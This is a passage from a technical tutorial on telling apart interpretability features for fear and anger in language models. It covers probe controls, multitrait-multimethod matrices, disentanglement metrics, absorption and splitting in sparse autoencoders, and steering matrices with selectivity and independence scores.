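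| $s$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| $f$ | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| $f - a$ | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

An "afraid" probe along $s + f$ reaches an AUC of 0.74 on anger, even though fear and anger are not one feature. If they were, only $s$ would exist, and no direction could separate fear-only from anger-only stories. An AUC far below 0.5, as in the last row, is also a strong response, with the sign reversed.

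If the angry stories describe worse situations than the frightening ones, a single "bad situation" feature will also produce the result in the right-hand column, by responding more strongly to the angry stories. The researcher therefore has to match the stories for intensity, using readers' ratings, before treating this result as evidence of two features.

With more than two classes, a *confusion matrix* counts how often a classifier gives each label to stories of each kind. Making one for every layer shows at which layers the classifier can tell the kinds apart. The counts below are invented, with 100 stories of each kind.

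| True kind | Layer 4: fear | Layer 4: anger | Layer 4: neither | Layer 20: fear | Layer 20: anger | Layer 20: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 48 | 44 | 8 | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Anger | 45 | 47 | 8 | 11 | 85 | 4 |
| Neither | 7 | 8 | 85 | 3 | 4 | 93 |

Accuracy at layer 4 is 60%, well above the 33% from guessing. But when the classifier labels an emotional story fearful or angry, it picks the right emotion only 52% of the time, so it mostly detects that something is wrong in the story. At layer 20, it picks the right emotion 89% of the time. Researchers who report the best layer should choose it on one set of stories and measure its accuracy on another, since the best of 30 layers will look good partly by luck.

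### Two concepts, two methods

All of these comparisons can still reflect a single way of making features. Campbell and Fiske arranged the correlations among all combinations of trait and method in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For features, the entries are correlations between scores on the same new texts, and these can differ from the cosines between the vectors. Two directions at right angles can have correlated scores if the texts vary along both at once:

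$$r(u \cdot h,\, v \cdot h) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

The new texts should therefore follow the crossed design, or the scores will correlate simply because the emotions do.

In the tables below, $F_1$ and $A_1$ are again the scores from story vectors, and $F_2$ and $A_2$ those from dialogue probes. The diagonal, in brackets, holds the reliabilities, which are correlations between scores from two halves of the training data. The numbers are invented. The first pair of features passes:

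| | $F_1$ | $A_1$ | $F_2$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | (0.90) | | | |
| $A_1$ | 0.46 | (0.88) | | |
| $F_2$ | **0.70** | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| $A_2$ | 0.28 | **0.68** | 0.40 | (0.86) |

The second pair fails:

| | $F_1$ | $A_1$ | $F_2$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | (0.92) | | | |
| $A_1$ | 0.82 | (0.90) | | |
| $F_2$ | **0.50** | 0.47 | (0.86) | |
| $A_2$ | 0.45 | **0.52** | 0.78 | (0.87) |

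The bold values are correlations between different methods' scores for the same concept, and they are clearly above zero in both tables. In the passing table, they average 0.69, compared with 0.29 for scores that share neither concept nor method. In the failing table, the averages are 0.51 and 0.46. With 500 texts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so this difference of 0.05 could easily be noise.

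The harder condition requires agreement to exceed the correlation between fear and anger within one method. The failing pair falls far short, with agreement of 0.51 against a correlation of 0.80. Here the method explains more than the concept does. Using the same method for fear and anger raises their correlation by 0.34, from 0.46 to 0.80, compared with a rise of 0.14 in the passing table.

Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in a study of drives in laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as high as repeated measurements of either one (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. They thought studies of individual differences typically fail the harder condition, so failing it narrowly is weaker evidence against distinctness than the near-tie in the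 second table.

Their remaining condition is that the concepts show the same pattern of correlations in every block of the table. With two concepts, each method gives only one correlation between them, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding sadness as a third concept would make this test possible.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, object that raw correlations mix the relation between traits with measurement error. They estimate the correlations from several indicators per trait, correct for the error and test each comparison for significance. They also argue that a "method" can be of interest in itself. In their example of 18,047 students, the methods are school subjects, and a student's interest in physics can really differ from their interest in biology. Likewise, a low correlation between a feature for fear in stories and one for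 fear in dialogues could mean that one of the features is bad, or that the model represents a character's fear differently from a speaker's.

Language researchers have applied this reasoning mainly outside the study of internal features. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends the matrix for measures of bias, for instance to check that a score for gender bias doesn't just follow grammatical gender. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) compares a survey question with a reworded version of itself and with a similarly worded question about something else. The reworded version's embedding should be more similar to the original's. This is the most demanding of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the matrix for models' outputs, with direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the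 methods.

### Scores for many features at once

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of latents, too many for a table of correlations. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) finds the latent that correlates most strongly with each concept and averages these correlations. For $k$ concepts, with $z_i$ the value of latent $i$ and $y_j$ the label for concept $j$,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r\big(z_{i(j)},\, y_j\big), \qquad i(j) = \arg\max_i |r(z_i, y_j)|$$

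This version, from Mueller and colleagues, allows one latent to be the best match for two concepts. Suppose fear and anger are uncorrelated in the texts, one latent is their sum, and every other latent is noise. The sum correlates with each emotion at 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71 even though no latent represents just one emotion. Joshi and colleagues match every concept to a different latent, which would lower the score to about 0.35.

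Even the stricter version can give noise a high score. When Joshi and colleagues tested it on artificial representations with known contents, it reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many features as samples. Searching for the best match inflates the score, because the largest of $m$ random correlations over $n$ texts is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, which is 0.25 for 16,384 latents and 300 texts. Mueller and colleagues avoid this inflation by choosing the latent on one dataset and measuring its correlation on another.

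Correlated concepts cause a separate problem that more data doesn't solve. If fear and anger correlate at $\rho$, a latent that is their sum correlates with each at $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. At $\rho = 0.9$ this is 0.97, so the latent looks like a nearly perfect match for either concept even though it mixes both. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in general, the MCC of mixed features approaches 1 as the correlation between concepts becomes extreme.

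Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed two scores that look at mixing directly. They train a model to predict each concept from all the features and record the importance $R_{ij}$ of feature $i$ for concept $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$. The *disentanglement* of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

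where $K$ is the number of concepts. It is 1 if the feature matters for one concept only and 0 if it matters equally for all. For a feature with importances of 0.9 for fear and 0.1 for anger,

$$D = 1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 = 0.53$$

If the researcher adds two concepts unrelated to the feature, the logarithms have base 4 and the feature scores 0.77. Disentanglement scores are therefore comparable only when computed over the same number of concepts, and a researcher can raise them by adding irrelevant concepts.

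Conversely, *completeness* measures how far a concept depends on a single feature. It applies the same formula to each column of $R$, divided by its sum, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. Two redundant "afraid" latents can both have a disentanglement of 1, and only completeness would reveal the duplication. But with 16,384 latents, a concept spread evenly over ten of them still has a completeness of 0.76.

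Both scores also depend on the model that makes the predictions. For one image model, Eastwood and Williams found an average disentanglement of 0.67 with a sparse linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, a representation that had lost nine of ten concepts still had perfect disentanglement, because the score covers only the features present. For thoroughly mixed features, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features per concept went from 1.5 to 10. Sparse autoencoders usually have far more than 10 latents per concept tested, so a high score needs to be compared with the score for the same number of random features.

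### Readable is not the same as used

A powerful enough probe may succeed because of its own training. To address this, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added a score for how powerful a predictor has to be to recover the concepts. Earlier, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every word had a random but fixed tag. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

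A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of an intervention. Layers can also rank differently by this gap than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the larger gap (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

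Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control tests pure memorisation, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags don't stop a model from representing which word it is reading, so a probe that extracts information well will also do well on the control.

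Researchers still use control tasks, but can design them to test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into the model. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with average AUC gaps of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. For fear and anger, researchers could similarly shuffle the emotion labels among stories on the same topic. If the probe still does well on the shuffled labels, it is using the topic.

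Passing such a control makes it more credible that the activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it. If every later layer used only $s$, a probe along $f - a$ would still have an AUC of 0.98. Analyzing $h$ alone can't rule this out, because the analysis doesn't include the later layers. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that their signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well vectors steered six models, but they left open whether the models use the separation or it is only a geometric property of the activations.

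## Finding redundant and mixed features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents without labels, so a search for "fear" may turn up six candidate latents, or one that activates on most frightening texts but not on those about illness. Both can happen even if the model represents fear along a single direction, because SAE training rewards sparsity. Before comparing fear with anger, the researcher has to find out which latents belong to the same concept and which mix several concepts.

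### How the sparsity penalty produces splitting and absorption

A common training loss for an SAE is

$$|h - \hat h|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where no $z_i$ is negative and each latent's direction has length 1. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum makes every active latent costly. Some SAEs instead keep only the largest few entries of $z$, so each active latent uses up part of a fixed budget.

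*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects a general concept and a specific one that never appears without it. Suppose the activations contain a direction $g$ on every word that starts with S, and also a direction $t$ on the word "short", where $g$ and $t$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $g + t$, which an SAE can represent in two ways.

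| Solution | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Active latents | Sum of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, along $g$ | 1, along $t$ | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 1.41, along $g + t$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the absorbed one has fewer active latents and a smaller sum of latent values. The encoder, which computes $z$ from $h$, only has to give the "starts with S" latent the weights $g - t$ and replace negative results with zero. That latent is then 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". This is *absorption*, in which a general latent is inactive where a more specific latent includes its direction.

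Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with artificial activations made from four directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one direction occur in 25% of samples and a second in 5%, only in samples that contained the first. The latent for the common direction now switched off whenever the rarer one appeared. By the arithmetic above, absorption lowers the average penalty for these two directions from 0.30 to 0.27.

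They found the same pattern in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent in layer 3 picked out words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the relevant words it catches.) This latent did not activate on "short", but a second latent, for the word "short" itself, did. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it.

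*Splitting* happens when several specific latents together cover a general concept. In another SAE for the same model, one latent activated on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why larger SAEs do this more. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but then every coloured shape activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one at a time. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified case with two latents that both ways of enforcing sparsity favour splitting and absorption over separate latents.

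The same incentive applies to the earlier example, where frightening texts have the activation $s + f$ and angry ones $s + a$, with $s$ of length 2 and $f$ and $a$ of length 1. On a frightening text, separate latents for $s$ and $f$ incur a sparsity penalty of $2 + 1 = 3$, while a single latent along $s + f$ incurs $\sqrt 5 = 2.24$. Training therefore favours an "afraid" latent and an "angry" latent that each contain the bad-situation part. These latents never activate on the same single-emotion text, even though $s$ makes up most of both directions. If texts with both emotions are common, a third latent along $s + f + a$ reduces the penalty on them further. The "afraid" latent then stops activating on texts that are both frightening and angry, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it responds to pure fear. Comparing its activation in the "both" and "fear only" cells of the crossed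 design reveals this gap.

### Checks for redundancy

The redundancy check that takes the least compute is the cosine between two latents' decoder directions, or *decoder cosine*. Leask and colleagues tested what a high value means by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. For GPT-2 Small, latents whose cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. More similar latents tended to worsen it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. For Gemma 2 2B they set the threshold at 0.4, so a cutoff that works for one SAE may not work for another.

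*Co-activation* measures how often two latents are active on the same texts, for instance as the number of texts that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. A low value is weak evidence of distinct concepts, because split latents rarely activate together. The two measures are more informative in combination:

| Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Explanations to test |
|---|---|---|
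| High | High | Two copies of one concept |
| High | Near zero | One concept split by context, or two concepts with a common part |
| Low | High | Two concepts that often occur together |
| Low | Near zero | Unrelated concepts, or absorption by a very specific latent |

Comparing latents by the texts that activate them most strongly has the same weakness as comparing them by co-activation. The latents for "l" and "L" share no top texts, although both indicate the same letter.

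A better check is whether one latent helps predict the concept once the other is known. Suppose latent A activates on 60 of 100 frightening stories and on nothing else, which gives it an F1 of 0.75. If latent B activates only on the other 40, using both raises F1 to 1, so the concept is split between them. If B activates on the same 60 stories, F1 stays at 0.75, and B is a duplicate. An anger latent wouldn't improve the prediction of fear either, so to distinguish it from a duplicate, the researcher has to repeat the test with anger as the target, where only the anger latent should help.

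Chanin and colleagues looked for splits into more than two parts by training probes on the best $k$ latents, with $k$ from 1 to 15. To choose the latents, they fitted a probe with a penalty on its weights and kept the latents with the largest weights. A clear jump in F1 when $k$ increases by one indicates a split, and for "starts with L" the jump came at $k = 2$. The point where the curve levels off suggests how many latents to treat as a group. Researchers should compare the F1 at that point with that of a probe on the full activations, since the SAE may have spread the rest of the concept over many narrow latents or failed to reconstruct it. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the best single latents fell short of ordinary probes in every SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

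*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines five latents with coffee-related labels from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five latents responded. The latent with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five lists, so the labels didn't explain how the latents differed. The latents still behaved differently, so this doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Ten hand-picked terms per label are also too few to determine what each latent covers.

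### Checks for mixture

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, so they can miss a second concept that activates it more weakly. They can avoid this by sampling examples from the whole range of activation. Ronge and colleagues found that a latent labelled as discussion of climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, so the label can't explain most of its activations, even if it explains the strongest.

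Another check is to write counterexamples to the label. Ronge and colleagues found that a layer 29 latent labeled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they steered negatively with this latent, the model replaced "coffin" with words such as "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. Another latent, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, responded after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not to the word "coffee" alone. The researchers picked these cases to show that such failures exist, so the cases don't indicate how common the failures are. They also don't settle whether a latent mixes concepts or merely has the wrong label, since the first latent could be a single feature for the spelling "coff".

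For an "afraid" latent, good negative examples are angry stories with equally bad events, calm stories with darkness and footsteps, and sentences that use "afraid" politely, as in "I'm afraid we're closed". Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They call the support strong only if the label has been tested on difficult negative examples and there is evidence that it distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

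Counterexamples show where a latent activates when it shouldn't. A latent can also fail to activate when it should, and *feature sensitivity* measures this as the share of suitable new texts that do activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a latent, without any label, and asked for ten new ones of the same kind. They counted how many of these activated the latent. They sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 of them met the conditions for testing.

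Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of their labels, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity was measured on only ten texts per latent, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A latent that responds to 70% of such texts in the long run would still score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for scores of 0.2 or less.

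The generated texts might also have lacked the concept, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing the source of each text. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent, readers judged 79% indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, and they judged 83% of further real examples the same way. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. Greater absorption in wider SAEs could explain this, but the study didn't test that. The study also excluded rare latents and those that needed long context, so it may underestimate the problem.

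Low sensitivity can make two latents look more distinct than they are. An "afraid" latent that is inactive on most texts will also be inactive on most angry ones. Its low response to anger is evidence that it is distinct from an "angry" latent only if it responds reliably to new frightening texts similar in length and intensity to the angry ones.

### Taking a steering vector apart

Vectors made without an SAE can be mixtures too. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a difference-in-means vector into parts. They matched each activation from texts containing the concept to the most similar activation from texts without it, and subtracted one from the other. This gave thousands of small steering vectors instead of one average. They trained an SAE with only 16 latents on these differences, steered a model with each latent's direction, and had a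 language model describe how the steered model's answers changed. They then used other language models to remove irrelevant, poorly described and overlapping directions.

One vector contrasted answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. The researchers split it into directions for cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. To test whether these parts mixed fewer concepts than the original vector, they used both to steer answers to 128 unrelated instructions, and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer. They then measured how similar the named concepts were across instructions, using the average cosine between their text embeddings. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, this was 0.205 with the original vector and 0.329 with the parts.

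The parts were more consistent on average than the original vector in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the eighth, the original vector already concentrated on one topic and scored 0.504, compared with 0.438 for its parts. Different parts also changed the answers in distinguishable ways. In a vector contrasting unsafe with safe answers, some parts corresponded to refusing the request, so parts of the same vector could work against each other.

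Choosing the clearest parts would raise consistency even if the SAE had found nothing useful. To test for this effect, Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen differences. Selection explained some of the improvement, but the SAE directions did better than the random differences in most settings. If part of an "afraid" vector raised anger without raising fear, that would suggest the vector mixes two concepts. Parts for fear of illness and fear of attack would show only that fear has varieties, since an SAE trained on differences can split one concept into several, as other SAEs can.

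### Labels that fit many latents

Labels are a poor guide to whether two latents differ. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone applied to 101 latents. If $n_a$ latents out of $N$ have the label $a$, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is

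$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

This came to 2.85 bits, as if each label left a choice among about seven latents.

Latents in such a *label collision* may be redundant, or their shared label may just be too short to distinguish them. Many latents with the same label were in different layers or models, and some of the "plural nouns" latents are, according to the notes on them, specific to algebra or to scientific text. The ten latents labelled "she" and the nine labelled "he" are better candidates for redundancy, since each group came from a single place in one model.

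McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to separate these cases. For latents A and B that activate on similar texts, a language model is given A's label and a pair of texts, one that activates only A and one that activates only B. Without seeing the activations, it picks the text more likely to activate A. If the label fits both latents equally well, the model is right about half the time. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on real latents. The score would also need enough texts that activate only one of the two latents, and near-duplicates may have too few.

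Common automatic scores measure only how well a label predicts one latent's activations, so two latents with the same label can both score well. Earlier work cited by McCann found similar scores for SAEs trained on randomly initialised models and SAEs trained on trained models. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the latent. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of about 250 latents in each of two models, changing one step at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents, where 1 is perfect. For the most stable score, in which a language model uses the label to predict which texts activate the latent, reliability was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other when they only reworded the label.

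Reliability fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a different random set of activating examples from the same corpus. For three of the four scores tested, the ten best latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less. Low reliability can partly reflect small differences in quality between latents, but a researcher who picks the "afraid" latent with the highest score from a single run is still choosing largely by luck. Repeating the labelling with several draws and averaging the scores reduces this problem.

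### Whether there is one right set of latents

These checks would matter less if a good enough SAE always found the same basic concepts. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some latents from the larger SAEs improved the reconstruction when added to the smaller SAEs, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

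Leask and colleagues tested whether latents were atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs. Labeling the latent "Einstein" doesn't conflate concepts, but treating it as a latent about Germany would. The results show that making SAEs larger isn't enough to find canonical units, though Leask and colleagues leave open whether such units exist and could be found another way.

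Uniqueness also requires that separate training runs find the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched latents one to one between SAEs trained on different amounts of data. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had a close match in a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The share rose to 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Even the smallest training set gave a reconstruction close to the reference. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with latents that another run would not produce. The 29% doesn't estimate agreement between two fully trained SAEs, because one SAE in each comparison was trained on less data.

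Ghosh and colleagues also review studies of runs that differ only in their random starting point. The runs produced substantially different latents, but those latents spanned similar spaces. One proposed explanation is that the unstable latents are different ways of dividing the same small subspace. The researcher should therefore check whether a second run separates fear and anger in the same way, not only whether it has a latent with the same label. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues note that finding a latent again doesn't establish what it means.

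### Splitting as a defect or a choice of resolution

Jin and colleagues regard splitting as a defect. Separate latents for algebra and geometry can hide a general concept of mathematics that the model uses, and they take up room that other concepts could have had. Their training method adds a penalty for each latent $i$ and the latent $j$ with the most similar direction:

$$\rho^2\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_j\|\big)$$

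Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions, set to zero if negative, and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over a batch of training examples. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in 100 examples. A single latent that activates on all of them has a norm of 10, while two latents that activate on 50 examples each have norms that sum to $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. The usual penalty on the sum of activations doesn't discourage the split, because that sum is 100 either way.

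Over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, the method lowered the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07 with no loss of reconstruction quality. The number of latents per concept fell only from 1.10 to 1.04, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that the method reduces splitting is much weaker. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design that trains nested groups of latents, had a lower absorption rate (0.04) but slightly worse reconstruction.

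The average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour also fell, from 0.33 to 0.10. Because the penalty pushes similar directions apart, a low cosine between "afraid" and "angry" in such an SAE is weak evidence about the model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions, which could well include fear and anger.

Chanin and colleagues say that splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since split latents such as "l" and "L" are easy to find and either level of detail may be useful. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Absorption is harder to defend as a choice about level of detail, because the general latent fails to activate in cases that look arbitrary and aren't covered by its label.

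Which view is right depends on the use. For a monitor that flags angry messages, splitting does little harm if the researcher includes every anger latent and the group responds reliably to newly written angry texts. To remove anger from a model, the researcher also has to remove the parts of anger that more specific latents have absorbed. Two latents labelled "fear of illness" and "fear of attack" are not enough to show that the model itself distinguishes these fears. The latents should also separate the two kinds of fear on new texts and recur in another training run, and changing one should affect the model's behaviour differently from changing the other. If both changes have the same effect wherever the model uses fear, a coarser SAE or a single group of latents describes the model better.

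## Steering one feature and measuring its effect on other concepts

To find out whether fear can change without anger, the researcher has to change one and measure the other. The procedure is the same for two concepts or fifty:

1. On pilot prompts, choose a feature for each concept, a layer to steer and a strength.
2. Steer with one feature at a time while the model continues a fixed set of prompts.
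3. Rate every continuation for every concept, and subtract the ratings of continuations written without steering.
4. Enter the average changes in a *steering matrix*, with a row for each steered feature and a column for each measured concept.

The prompts must allow every concept to appear in the answers, because the answer to an arithmetic question, for example, will rarely become angrier. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) makes this point and fills such matrices for dozens of behaviours in three open-weight models. It gives a behaviour a row only if steering it significantly shifts its own rating in the intended direction. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 behaviours passed this check, and the others stayed in the matrix as columns only. Without the check, a feature that does nothing would have no cross-effects and so would seem to affect only its own concept.

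The ratings should come from readers, or from a separate model that sees only the text. If the "angry" feature itself is used to measure anger, the measurement includes a cross-effect caused by the similarity between the vectors. For example, if the "afraid" and "angry" vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, adding the first to the activations raises the score on the second by 0.8 before any later layer processes the change.

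### Selectivity and independence

The matrix below is invented. Its entries are changes in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, that a rater finds the emotion in the text.

| Steered feature | Fear | Anger | Surprise | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Anger | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Surprise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| **Independence** | 1.67 | 3.0 | 3.0 | |

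The two scores come from Mueller and colleagues. With $S_{ij}$ for the change in concept $j$ when steering the feature for concept $i$,

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ji}|}$$

Selectivity is the diagonal entry divided by the sum of the other entries in its row, which are the feature's effects on other concepts. For fear, that is $2.0/(0.5 + 0.3) = 2.5$. Independence is the same diagonal entry divided by the sum of the other entries in its column, which are other features' effects on that concept. For fear, that is $2.0/(1.0 + 0.2) = 1.67$. Fear scores lower on independence because the anger feature raises fear by 1.0, twice as much as the fear feature raises anger.

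If "afraid" and "angry" were one feature, both rows of the matrix would show fear and anger rising in the same proportion. Here the fear feature raises fear four times as much as anger, while the anger feature raises anger 1.8 times as much as fear. One number summarises the comparison:

$$\sqrt{\frac{S_{FA}\,S_{AF}}{S_{FF}\,S_{AA}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 1.0}{2.0 \times 1.8}} = 0.37$$

This number is 1 for a single feature and 0 if either cross-effect is absent. As long as effects are proportional to steering strength, it doesn't depend on that strength or on the units of the ratings. If the rest of the model responded to fear and anger through dot products with the same two vectors, the number would equal the vectors' cosine similarity.

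Because both scores use sums, they are comparable only for the same list of concepts. Adding concepts to the matrix can only lower selectivity. The absolute values in the sums also turn noise into apparent cross-effects. Suppose a feature raises fear by 2.0 and has no effect on ten other concepts, but each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The ten absolute errors add up to about 0.8, which gives a perfectly selective feature a score of 2.5. Researchers should therefore publish the signed matrix with confidence intervals and use the scores only as a summary.

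Each concept Mueller and colleagues test has several values, such as news, science and fantasy for a text's domain, and they also leave entries for other values of the same concept out of their sums. This makes sense for domains, because a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less fantastical. But if a researcher entered fear, anger and surprise as values of a single "emotion" concept, this rule would exclude the cross-effects the researcher wants to measure. The researcher has to enter related emotions as separate concepts, each with its own yes-or-no rating. Making raters pick one emotion per text would also distort the results, because a text whose label changed from "anger" to "fear" would no longer count as angry, even if it was as angry as before.

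### A test with known concepts

Mueller and colleagues generated their controlled sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and scientific. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The researchers could set how strongly positive sentiment and the science domain correlated in the training data by repeating sentences that had both.

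They trained several types of SAE on activations from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Before steering, the latents looked well separated. They scored high on disentanglement, and simple probes could recover the concepts from them almost perfectly. Completeness was low, and a probe generally needed about ten latents per concept before its performance levelled off. Based on these scores, the researchers expected that if steering failed, it would be because it moved the intended concept too little.

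For each value of each concept, they picked the latent that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added only the resulting change in the decoder's output to the model's activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in log-odds for every value. The table shows average scores for three types of SAE at a training correlation of 0.1. Ordinary (ReLU) SAEs penalize the sum of latent activations, Top-K SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active, and SSAEs learn from differences between pairs of sentences.

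| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Steering moved the intended concepts, but the scores were low because it also moved the others. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so the sum for a positive-sentiment latent includes eight cross-effects. At a selectivity of 0.25, those eight add up to four times the main effect, so each averages half of it. At 0.84, each averages about 15% of the main effect. A shift in tense counts twice in the sum, once for past and once for present, so the scores look somewhat worse than they would if each concept counted once.

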